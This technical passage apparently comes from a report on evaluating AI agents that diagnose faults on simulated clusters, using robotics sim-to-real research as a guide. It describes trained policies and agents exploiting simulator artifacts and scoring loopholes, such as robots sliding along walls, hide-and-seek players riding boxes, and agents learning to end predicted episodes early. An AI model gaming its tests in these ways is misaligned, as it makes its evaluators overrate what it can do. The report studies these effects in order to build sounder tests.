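They compared this program with four published methods on eleven sets of failures from four benchmarks, taking those methods' scores from the original papers. The table shows how often each method's first guess was correct, and includes the later results on a harder set of failures.

| Published method | Its score on the earlier benchmark | Simple rules on the same benchmark | Its score on the harder set |
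|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 24%, average of six sets | 58% | 36% |
| Nezha | 87% and 93% | 93% and 91% | 4% |
| Eadro | 99% and 97% | 81% and 83% | 16% |
| ART | 72% | 63% | 4% |

The simple rules did better on seven of the eleven sets. They did clearly worse on Eadro's two sets, and Fang and colleagues attribute this largely to the similarity between failures in the training and test data. The comparison with BARO is somewhat unfair, because BARO uses only metrics, while the simple rules also use logs and traces. Three of BARO's six sets consist entirely of programming errors, which often show up in the logs.

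The simple program succeeded mainly because only the broken service showed strong symptoms in 68% of the 737 cases. Symptoms counted as strong when a relevant metric or error count rose past a threshold, such as twice its normal level. An engineer could have found the cause in these cases by looking for the one unusual line on a chart. In another 18%, no service showed strong symptoms, so there may not have been enough evidence for any method to find the cause. Only 14% had stronger symptoms somewhere other than the source, as happens when a database slows down and the services that depend on it start to fail.

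The simulated applications also did little. In seven of the sets, a request passed through at most two or three services in a row. One application with 69 services used only 27 of them to answer requests, and another received about one request every seven seconds. Almost every case lacked some of the telemetry that Fang and colleagues considered necessary for its type of fault.

They then built a harder set on a train-booking application with 50 services. A program imitated customers booking in different ways, generating an average of 16 requests a second, each of which passed through up to seven services. They injected 9,152 faults of 31 types and kept only those that made requests fail or slowed them noticeably for users.

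Of these injections, 84.4% had no such effect. Some strained the processor or memory too little to matter, while others strained it so much that the operating system stopped the injection program. Many changed code that no customer request used. A tester who scored these runs as failures would have blamed the diagnosis methods for missing problems that barely existed. The remaining 1,430 cases covered 25 types of fault.

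Eleven published methods averaged 21% on the harder set, and the best, MicroRCA, reached 37%. The simple rules reached 28%, but their first five guesses included the right service in 80% of cases, more than for any published method. Almost every method failed when the fault was a shifted clock or a random wrong answer from the system that looks up network addresses. Several did well when a container, the package in which a service runs, had stopped.

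The harder set also changed the order of the methods. Of the four methods in the table, BARO had the lowest earlier score and the highest new one. The earlier scores came from different benchmarks, so they couldn't be compared fairly, though a buyer might well have used them to rank the methods.

The lower scores may not be closer to what an operator would see, because none of the eleven methods is an agent built on a language model and none of the harder cases is a real incident. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of faults may not match production. Their filter also removes subtle failures that users don't notice. That omission would be serious on a training cluster, where a GPU that produces wrong numbers can spoil a model while the job appears to run normally. A cluster tester could instead keep any fault that eventually slows the job or changes its results.

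Before testing an agent, the builder of a simulated cluster can repeat the easy part of this study and check how many of the faults a few fixed rules can find. If the rules find most of them, a high score is weak evidence of the agent's ability to investigate.

### Background noise and compound failures

*SREGym*, the set of 90 problems on running cloud software, uses several of these methods to make the problems harder for agents. Each problem has one or more faults and separate checks on the agent's diagnosis and repair. *SREGym* has 47 basic faults, called primitives, including stopped programs, wrong settings, faulty code, overload, failed requests to the operating system and damaged disk sectors. Where possible, it injects the underlying defect rather than only its symptoms.

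Some faults work only on certain targets. A database fault, for example, needs a database. There are 3,623 workable pairs of fault and target, and the 90 problems use 2.5% of them. That percentage is less informative than it looks, because 3,475 of the pairs are the same 25 general faults applied to 139 different targets. Adding problems that use another hundred of those pairs would raise the percentage, but a tester might learn less from them than from one new hardware fault. Only nine pairs involve faults in a server's hardware or operating system kernel.

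Noise in SREGym consists of small, temporary disturbances unrelated to the main fault. For example, a healthy program restarts, the network slows, or another program uses up a server's processor. In the noisy runs, two such disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each, so the agent had to work out which symptoms came from the main fault.

Compound failures involve several faults or events. In one problem, a wrong network port blocks users' requests while an unrelated mistake keeps a monitoring program from starting. The agent should see that the port is more urgent. In other problems, several components fail together because they depend on the same thing.

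A metastable failure continues after the event that triggered it has ended. In SREGym's example, services time out a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. With 3,000 requests arriving every second, a brief shortage of processor time makes them all time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Something similar could happen on a training cluster if thousands of GPUs tried to reload a checkpoint at once from slow storage and kept retrying.

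The developers tested three agents: Stratus, which is built to repair cloud systems, and Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding agents. They ran Stratus with two different language models. Each set-up attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without, with a 30-minute limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the location, nature and extent of the fault, and the agent needed about seven positive answers to pass. A program checked whether the repair had worked. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed with a human expert 95 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran inside two of the agents, but two other judge models agreed with it on 88 and 91 of the 100 diagnoses.

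The table gives the percentage of runs in which both diagnosis and repair were correct. The first figure is without noise and the second is with it.

| Agent and model | 34 problems from older benchmarks | 43 similar problems | 13 new kinds of failure | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 / 52.0 | 70.5 / 56.6 | 28.2 / 48.7 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 45.1 | 58.9 / 44.2 | 17.9 / 10.3 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
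| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 / 51.0 | 61.2 / 50.4 | 15.4 / 17.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 32.6 / 30.2 | 10.3 / 12.8 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

Without noise, every set-up did much worse on the new kinds of failure. In one of these problems, a damaged disk occasionally returned read errors. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried it three times without noise, and none of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed the application, often for handling the errors badly, and never suggested that the disk might be faulty. In the metastable failures, they usually found the setting that triggered the overload, but when they did, they never also found the resource limit that made the system vulnerable.

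Noise lowered every set-up's overall score and changed the ranking. Stratus with Sonnet was slightly ahead of Codex without noise, but Codex led by six points with it. Stratus got worse at repair as well as diagnosis. Its repairs succeeded in 78.5% of runs without noise and 61.1% with it, while Claude Code's repair rate barely changed. A tester who used only a simulated cluster without noise would therefore have picked Stratus over Codex, even though noise affected Stratus more.

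All the agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. In one case, the real fault was a missing setting in the customer-facing part of an online shop. Stratus and Claude Code did not inspect that part in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the monitoring software.

Claude Code's success rate on the new failures rose from 28.2% to 48.7%, which is odd because noise should make them harder. But with thirteen problems and three runs each, the rise is only eight more successes in 39 runs and could easily be chance. Thirteen problems are enough to show that agents find these failures difficult, but too few to rank agents with similar scores.

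An agent can also repair a fault it has misunderstood. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 62% of repairs succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognized a symptom and tried a common remedy, and sometimes it noticed that the problem remained and tried again. Snapshot replay would count all of these as failures.

SREGym includes no training jobs, but the weakness on hardware faults is still worrying because GPU memory and internal-bus devices caused about 41% of Meta's interruptions. Many GPU faults produce an explicit error, however, so they may be easier to recognize than SREGym's damaged disk. A cluster tester would have to include faults with and without explicit errors.

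### Choosing weights for the final score

SREGym's overall score counts every problem equally, so the new kinds of failure, which are 13 of the 90 problems, make up 14% of the score. Claude Code's score of 60.7% without noise would fall to 53% if each of the three groups counted equally. Neither figure measures how many incidents Claude Code would solve for a particular operator, whose mix of faults is different.

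In an invented example, a tester runs two agents on four classes of fault and takes the frequency and cost of each class from the operator's records.

| Fault class | Agent A solves | Agent B solves | Share of incidents | Share of lost time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed program | 95% | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Broken network link | 60% | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| Slow GPU | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Silent numerical error | 10% | 40% | 5% | 35% |

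If the four classes count equally, agent A scores 51%. A developer can use this score to judge how well the agent does across the range of faults, but it reflects performance on a real cluster only if all four classes are equally common. Weighted by share of incidents, agent A scores 0.70 × 95 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 10, or 80%. An engineer who wants to predict how many of next month's incidents the agent will solve should use the weighted score.

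Agent A scores only 40% when incidents are weighted by lost time. This is the share of lost time from incidents it could solve, assuming those last as long as others in their class. The score matters most to whoever pays for the idle GPUs. The agent would save less time than this, because its own repairs also take time.

Agent B scores 61% with equal weights, 74% when weighted by frequency and 56% when weighted by lost time. Agent A is therefore better at reducing the number of incidents that reach an engineer, and agent B is better at reducing lost time. Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, a buyer could choose the wrong agent by using the wrong weights.

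On real clusters, too, a fault's frequency can be a poor guide to how much disruption it causes. The numerical errors that Meta's engineers found slow to trace made up only 5.5% of the interruptions but probably took up a much larger share of the engineers' time.

Operators should also leave out incidents that never reach the agent. If an automatic system already restarts every crashed program, the other three classes make up 50%, 33% and 17% of the remaining incidents, and agent A's frequency-weighted score drops from 80% to 45%. Operators should count harmful actions separately, because an agent that solves 80% of incidents but destroys a healthy job in 2% of them may be worse than no agent.

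The weights also affect how many tests each class needs. A standard rule from survey sampling is to make the number of tests for a class proportional to w√(p(1−p)), where w is the class's weight in the final score and p is the agent's success rate on it. Classes with more weight or less certain outcomes get more tests. For agent A's lost-time score, a tester with 200 runs would give the four classes about 11, 62, 74 and 53. If the tester instead divided the runs by how often each class of incident occurs, the numbers would be 140, 30, 20 and 10, and the standard error of the score would be 5.2 points instead of 2.8. The tester doesn't know the success rates beforehand, but can estimate them roughly from a small first round of tests.

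## Randomizing the simulator

Even with a good library of scenarios, a tester must choose many settings that have little to do with the fault itself, such as how many servers the cluster has and how busy its network is. An agent may do well with one choice and badly with another. Roboticists faced the same problem when training policies. They often use domain randomization, which draws the simulator's parameters at random from set ranges so that success does not depend on one setting. The random noise that Jakobi and colleagues added to their Khepera simulator in 1995 served a similar purpose.

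### Training a policy on many simulators

An engineer starts by choosing parameters that are uncertain or that vary in reality, such as the weight of an object or the delay of a motor, and sets a range for each. At the start of every episode, meaning one attempt at the task, the computer draws a value for each parameter and so creates a slightly different simulator. The policy attempts the task there and collects a return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Training then adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all the draws:

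π* = the policy π that maximizes E over μ ~ ρ [ E over τ ~ p(τ | π, μ) [ r₀ + r₁ + … + r(T−1) ] ]

Here μ is one set of drawn parameters, ρ is the distribution they come from, τ is the trajectory of a T-step episode, and r is the reward at each step. The inner average is over chance events within one simulator, and the outer average is over simulators. The policy does not receive μ, so it must either behave in a way that works for most values of μ or infer from what happens during the episode which kind of simulator it is in. Because the objective is an average, a policy can fail completely in a rare simulator and still score very well.

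### Results on real robots

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to images by training a neural network to locate simple shapes on a table using only crude computer graphics. Each training image had different lighting, camera position, clutter and surface patterns, which were unrealistic plain colours, gradients or chequers. On real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

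The choice of parameters mattered. When Tobin and colleagues left clutter out of the training images, the average error on real, cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the puck's friction, the time between commands, and the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its standard value. They then tested four policies in the randomized simulator and on the real arm.

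| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized training, sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized training, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Training without randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

With memory, a policy can infer the puck's properties from how it moves. The four policies ranked in the same order in the randomized simulator as on the real arm, although the top three were only 8 points apart in simulation and 22 points apart in reality. Peng and colleagues also retrained the best policy with some parameters fixed. Its success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, to 29% with the time between commands fixed, and to 25% without sensor noise. Command timing and sensor noise therefore mattered most, though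 they are less obvious things to randomize than physical quantities such as mass.

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, and OpenAI researchers later automated it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) started each range as a single value based on measurements of the real hand. Their algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the upper or lower end of its range, draws the others from their own ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them, then moves the end outwards if the average is above a high threshold or back in if it is below a low one. The simulators therefore become more varied as the policy improves.

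Ordinary software worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, and the robot hand had to carry them out. In the measured trials, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. Using sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed at least half of a full scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished. A policy trained on manually set randomization ranges never reached halfway.

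In a simpler task, two policies had to turn a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. Both had trained for the same length of time, one on randomization ranges set by hand and the other on ranges set automatically. In simulation, the first averaged 42.5 successes and the second 40.5. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3. The randomized simulator ranked the policies in the wrong order, probably because the simulated test used the same hand-set ranges on which the first policy had trained. The lesson for clusters is to keep test settings separate from training settings, even if both are random.

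### Fitting the simulator to measurements

The main alternative is system identification, in which engineers measure the real system and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two behave the same way. Recent work finds drawbacks in both methods. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real system may lie outside the randomized ranges, and that very broad ranges can make a policy too cautious. According to *Phys2Real* (2025), randomized policies often settle on average behaviour that suits no object particularly well. Simulators fitted by system identification often need manual tuning and do not follow later changes in the real system.

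In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared measurement with randomization on a pendulum. The "real" pendulum was itself a simulation with a hidden mass and length, so they could repeat the experiment many times. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. A policy trained on the initial guess scored −771. The score improved to −344 after ten measurement runs and −337 after fifty, so the first ten brought nearly all the benefit. Without any measurement, training on a wide range that contained the true mass and length gave −749. Once measurements were available, randomizing by up to 50% around the fitted values worsened the score by 165 to 198 points.

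Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. The experiment also favoured measurement, because only the pendulum's mass and length were unknown and the simulator had exactly the right equations. A real robot has friction, delays and slack that a simulator may leave out, and no choice of mass and length can make up for them. Randomization did help when the initial guess was very poor and there were no measurements.

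Engineers can also combine the methods. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), developers drove each of a robot's joints back and forth at different speeds, fitted the simulated joints to the recorded motion, and then randomized the physics during training. They used wider ranges for the objects the robot handles than for the robot itself. This makes sense because engineers can measure their own robot but may know little about the next object it picks up.

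Many parameter settings can explain the same recorded motion, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, so fitting a simulator to that motion may not identify the right one. A block may be hard to push because it is heavy, because the table is rough, or both. Some roboticists therefore estimate the whole set of plausible combinations and sample simulator settings from it. Others look for better measurements. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) proposes robot movements that make the effects of different parameters easier to tell apart.

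Neither fitting nor randomization can adjust something the simulator has no parameter for. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that automatic widening acts only on the parameters the engineers selected, and that varying the images cannot correct wrong physics. Akkaya and colleagues had to write extra models of motor delay and slack before they could randomize either.

### Randomization for testing

Randomizing the simulator during training changes the policy, while randomizing it during a test shows how much a fixed agent's score depends on settings that the tester chose arbitrarily. The two uses need different ranges. By the end of the block task's training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although it is about 9.8 everywhere on Earth. Training with unrealistic gravity may teach a policy to adapt, but a test score averaged over the same range would mostly reflect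 conditions that no robot on Earth will meet, so the ranges for a test should be realistic.

A steady score over many draws is also easy to overrate. If the simulator can't represent a GPU that silently produces wrong numbers, no draw will include one, even if a tester varies the load, server names and packet loss rate a thousand times.

### A procedure for clusters

The procedure below applies the robotics method to clusters by analogy. The robot experiments do not show how much it would improve a cluster test. The tester keeps the fault and the success criterion fixed and varies everything else.

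| Parameter | What to draw | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Number of servers and switches, and how they connect | Inventories of the operator's clusters |
| Names | Names of servers, jobs and services | Any names in the operator's usual format |
| Load | Number, size and timing of other jobs | Records of the job scheduler |
| Noise | Unrelated warnings, restarts and brief slowdowns | Counts per hour in real logs |
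| Onset | When the fault starts and how fast it builds up | Past incident reports and stored metrics |
| Missing telemetry | Which readings are absent or late, and for how long | Gaps in stored metrics, especially during incidents |

Renaming the servers is the simplest check, because names should make no difference. If an agent's success rate changes under the new names, the agent was relying on the old ones. Noise needs more care, because SREGym adds it at one fixed rate and a randomized test would also vary that rate.

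For measured quantities, a reasonable starting range is the 5th to the 95th percentile of the operator's records, with the extremes tested separately. The shape of the distribution matters too. In the earlier scenario of a failing link, packet loss ranged from 0.01% to 2%. If the tester draws evenly from that range, only about 5% of the draws fall below 0.1%, compared with about 43% if the tester draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Peng and colleagues did for masses and friction. The tester should use whichever distribution is closer to the operator's records.

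The test should preserve correlations between real parameters. A busy hour on a cluster has more jobs, more congestion and probably more late readings. Sampling these independently would create hours with few jobs but heavy congestion. The tester can avoid this by picking a real hour at random and copying its load, noise and telemetry gaps into the simulator.

The tester needs to fit the simulator before randomizing it. To do this, the tester can run a healthy job in the simulator and adjust the network's speed and delay until the time per training step matches that of a real job of the same kind. A slow step may come from a slow link or from competing traffic, the same kind of ambiguity as with the heavy block and the rough table. The tester can separate the two causes by measuring the real link while the network is quiet. To check whether an injected fault is as severe as a real one, the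 tester needs a separate comparison with real runs.

Every agent should face the same draws, because otherwise one may get easier settings. Each agent should also attempt each draw several times, since an agent built on a language model may act differently on a second attempt at the same incident. Without repeats, the tester cannot separate that variation from the effect of the settings.

Snapshot replay allows less randomization. The tester can rename the servers in a recording or delete some of its readings, but varying the load or topology requires a new recording, because either change would have altered the readings.

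### Two agents with the same average

In an invented example, a tester runs two agents on the same 100 faults in each of eight randomly drawn clusters. The table lists two of each cluster's settings and the percentage of faults each agent solves.

| Draw | Other jobs | Missing readings | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 74% | 94% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | 5 | 1% | 72% | 91% |
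| 4 | 1 | 2% | 69% | 90% |
| 5 | 4 | 10% | 73% | 62% |
| 6 | 0 | 12% | 66% | 54% |
| 7 | 2 | 15% | 71% | 44% |
| 8 | 5 | 20% | 68% | 32% |

Both agents average 70%. Agent A's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, which chance alone could produce with 100 faults per draw. Agent B's have a standard deviation of 25 points, and its worst score is 32%, compared with 66% for agent A.

Missing telemetry appears to be the cause, since agent B does well in draw 3, which has five other jobs, and badly in draw 6, which has none. To confirm this, the tester can repeat draw 8 with complete telemetry and change nothing else. If agent B's score rises to about 90%, the missing telemetry was responsible.

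The averages are equal only because half of the draws had large gaps. If large gaps affect one real incident in ten, agent B would solve about 88% and agent A about 70%. If they affect eight in ten, which is possible if machines often stop reporting when they fail, agent B would solve about 57% and agent A would still solve about 70%. A tester who used only one cluster, with complete telemetry, would have reported that agent B led by at least 20 points and would have had no reason to ask about gaps.

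A report on such a test should therefore give the mean, the standard deviation, the worst draw with its settings, and the number of draws. Readers need the number of draws because the worst score tends to fall with more draws. Eight draws have a 43% chance of including none of the hardest tenth of the settings. The formula used earlier for counting incidents gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 28.4, so a tester needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one of those settings.

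The automatic widening algorithm can also estimate how much variation a policy can handle. Akkaya and colleagues ran it on their hand-set policy without training the policy further, and let the ranges move until they stopped changing. A cluster tester could similarly raise the share of missing readings until an agent's success rate drops below 60%. For agent B, that happens when between 10% and 12% of readings are missing. An operator can compare this limit with the share of readings missing from its own records.

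### Ranges that produce impossible incidents

Wide ranges can create incidents that could not happen. Rizvi and Tomar limited their randomization to 50% around the estimate because wider settings made the pendulum behave pathologically. On a simulated cluster, careless randomization might put a job for 128 servers on a network that has only 64, start a fault after the job has finished, or let a link lose half its packets while the job runs at full speed. Other incidents are possible but unsolvable, such as one where the simulator removes every reading that could identify the faulty machine.

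These incidents can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose 30 of 100 draws contain no usable evidence. One agent solves 56 of the other 70 and reports that it cannot find the cause in the 30, which is what an engineer would want. A weaker agent solves 49 of the 70 and guesses in the 30. If 10 of its guesses are right, it ranks first with 59 correct answers to the better agent's 56.

A program can catch many such draws before the agent starts. It can check that the job fits on the cluster and runs normally, that the fault then changes something measurable, and that the readings needed to locate the fault exist. The second check matters because most of the faults Fang and colleagues injected had no noticeable effect on users. An engineer can review the most extreme of the remaining draws.

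The tester should record how many draws they reject and why. If most of the rejected draws come from one end of a range, that range is too wide. The tester should not reject a draw just because it makes the test difficult. If a real power failure once took out half of an operator's monitoring along with the servers, a test with half the readings missing belongs in the set.

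## Finding simulator artifacts that agents exploit

A simulator artifact is a feature of the simulator or its scoring that the real system lacks. Randomizing the simulator's settings does not remove these artifacts. Some let an agent succeed in ways that would not work on a real cluster, and others make a correct repair count as a failure. Both kinds can change how agents rank, but testers can find many of them before running anything on real hardware.

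### Why optimization finds simulator errors

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat whatever raised its score. This happens whether the higher score came from a skill or from a mistake in the simulator. If a mistake offers an easier way to score, training will often lead the policy to exploit it after enough attempts.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of one such mistake. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation policies in both the real room and the simulated one. Each policy had to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

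In Habitat, the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped as soon as it touched an obstacle. Many simulators and video games allow sliding because it makes movement smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a shortcut through the wall.

With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded in almost all its simulated runs, but success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off without retraining the policies, it rose to 0.844. On a second score, which gives less credit for longer routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. They also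 tried various amounts of motor noise, but the best setting had none, as in the original, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off.

Sliding helped even policies that had trained without it. One of them, which used only a colour camera, scored 0.69 for route length in simulation with sliding, 0.42 without it and 0.44 on the real robot. An agent may therefore benefit from an artifact on a simulated cluster even if it has never trained there. Turning sliding off made the simulator underestimate another policy, whose score dropped from 0.80 to 0.44 but was 0.58 on the real robot. *Out of the Box* (2021) points out that the room was also unusually easy, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), kept sliding off so that its policies could not exploit it.

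Some exploits appear only after very long training. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of simulated players trained at hide-and-seek. The players could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in over the ramps, and the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. Reaching this stage took about 132 million games, and the researchers expected no further strategies.

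After 380 million games, the seekers began riding boxes to the shelter. The simulator let players move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so a player standing on a box could grip it and carry it along. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment allowed some of the players' strategies. Inspecting the players' behaviour after 200 million games would not have revealed box riding.

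A simulator built from recordings has a different weakness, because the recordings may contain no failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Developers can train walking policies in such a network instead of a physics simulator. The public training recording covers 200 seconds of simulated walking, and the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network from this recording, trained policies in three versions of it, and tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. The robot fell in every test episode, although the networks had predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes.

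The predicted rewards were also misleading. The three failed policies had predicted rewards of 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' released network had a predicted reward of only 2.1, but it fell in just 10% of its test episodes. The failed policies had moved into situations far from anything in the recording, where the network's errors inflated their predicted rewards.

Broader data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million further examples, including clumsy and random movements, and trained a new network on them. A policy trained on that network's predictions learned to end each predicted episode almost immediately, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking. Singh traced part of this failure to two mistakes in the network design. None of the tests used a real robot, and Singh built the physics simulator by hand, so the results provide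 little evidence of how often the same thing happens on hardware.

An operator who trained a neural network to imitate a cluster could have the same problem. If the training data came only from incidents that engineers repaired correctly, the network would have no examples of what happens after a bad repair, and might predict that every repair works.

Developers of agents built on general-purpose language models may try fifty sets of instructions on a simulated cluster and keep the one that scores highest. This selection favours instructions that happen to exploit an artifact, even though most of these agents have not had millions of attempts at one simulated cluster.

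### Artifacts that lower scores

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a robot policy placed an object correctly but failed because the simulator then flung the object away. In one episode, a robot put a can in a basket and let go. In one four-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although the robot wasn't touching it.

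A physics simulator checks at every time step whether solid objects overlap and pushes them apart if they do. PhysX, the simulator used here, has a fixed threshold in its distance calculation that causes errors with small pieces of a thin wall. It typically calculated that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the basket's wall when they were actually about 1.5 centimetres apart. It then corrected the whole false overlap in one step, which shot the can away.

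SimuGuard, the auditing tool that Zhou and colleagues built, records the state of the simulation at every time step. It flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than the robot or gravity could have moved it. It then rebuilds the scene from the same random seed and replays the recorded motor commands from the beginning, which reproduces the episode exactly. Finally, it repeats the replay with one parameter changed. Starting a tenth of a second before the flagged event, it limits the speed at which the simulator can push the object out of an overlap to one metre per second. Everything before that moment is identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the change.

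Zhou and colleagues audited a robot control model called LingBot-VA on five tasks involving baskets or stacked bowls. Of its 44 failures, 40 contained a flagged event, and 21 of those became successes when replayed with the speed limit. The artifact had also produced some false successes, since a can may fly up and land back in the basket. Of 19 successes with a flagged event, 10 became failures in the replay. Overall, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The speed limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without a flagged event.

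A replay repeats the recorded commands, so it can't show what the policy would have done next if the can had stayed put. The researchers corrected the threshold and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89 before the repair, and the simulator threw no objects out. Its score barely changed on 39 other tasks, so the repair had not made tasks easier in general.

The table compares LingBot-VA with another model, HyVLA, under four ways of scoring the five tasks.

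| Treatment of flagged episodes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Use the outcome of the replay | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave the episode out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes in the repaired simulator | 98% | 94% |

Excluding the flagged episodes is the easiest correction, but it removed nearly all of LingBot-VA's failures, including those that would have happened anyway. The last row is the most direct comparison, and its four-point difference could be due to chance. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of another 200 episodes in the repaired simulator. Its seven-point lead in the original simulator was therefore probably an artifact. The repaired simulator also gave the same ranking of five models as a real robot, while the original put HyVLA first.

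Exact replay is harder on a live simulated cluster, where timing varies between runs. A tester can still reissue the agent's recorded commands, without the agent, on several freshly restored copies of the cluster. Suppose the scoring program checks the training job's speed two minutes after a repair, and the tester suspects this is too soon. The tester replays the commands ten times with the two-minute check and ten times with a ten-minute check. If most runs fail with the two-minute check and most pass with the ten-minute check, the timing of the check caused the failures.

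### Traces of the fault-injection tool

On a simulated cluster, the agent may be able to see the tool that injects the fault. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives agents 59 recorded incidents from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The agent searches the logs, metrics and settings and submits a list of the components that caused the incident. The agent scores zero if it misses any of the true causes. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct.

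Some agents found the true cause but also listed the controller of Chaos Mesh, the fault-injection tool that had caused the incident. This counts as a false alarm, so an agent that lists one true cause and the controller scores 50%. The agent is right in a sense, but an operator's cluster would normally have no such tool, so the lost points don't measure a weakness that would matter there. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Artificial Analysis and IBM cite such false alarms as one reason longer investigations did not lead to higher scores, though they do not report how many points agents lost because they could see the tool.

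The tool can also make the test easier, since its records may point to the component it disturbed. Penalizing agents for naming the tool doesn't remove that clue. It is safer to run the tool outside the part of the system the agent can inspect and to delete its traces from recordings.

Another problem arises when the tool injects a symptom instead of a fault. To imitate a memory leak in one program, for instance, a tester might start a second program that fills the server's memory. The agent sees the memory run out and restarts the first program, which would be a sensible response to a real leak. But the memory stays full until the second program stops, so the agent fails the test. An agent that finds and stops the second program passes, although this skill is useless on a real cluster. If the second program stops by itself after ten minutes, an agent that does nothing for ten minutes also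 passes.

SREGym avoids some of these problems by injecting the underlying defect where it can. But on a training cluster, testers can't easily damage a GPU on purpose and will often have to imitate the symptoms. They can program the tool that does this to stop when the agent makes a suitable repair, such as moving the job off the affected server. They have to list the acceptable repairs in advance, because a correct repair missing from the list would count as a failure. If that list is too hard to write, they can score only the diagnosis.

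### Hints in the task text

The wording of a task can give an agent information that no operator would have. In OpenRCA, a benchmark built on production telemetry, the agent has to find what went wrong in a given half-hour. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) explains that the system it tested is given the number of root causes in each case, one or two, in advance, and that an answer with the wrong number scores zero. On a real cluster, an agent must decide whether to keep looking after it finds one fault. Many agents would probably do worse without the hint, since the agents in SREGym tended to settle on the first plausible problem.

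Gopal and Krishnan also show how much a single hint can improve results. They tested a simple rule that ranks components by how unusual their readings are. When they specified which set of metrics to use for each fault, the rule ranked the right component in its top three in 64.3% of cases. Without that hint, the figure was 14.3%, close to chance. With the hint, the rule also did better than four established statistical methods, so a reader who saw only the scores might have overestimated those methods' diagnostic ability.

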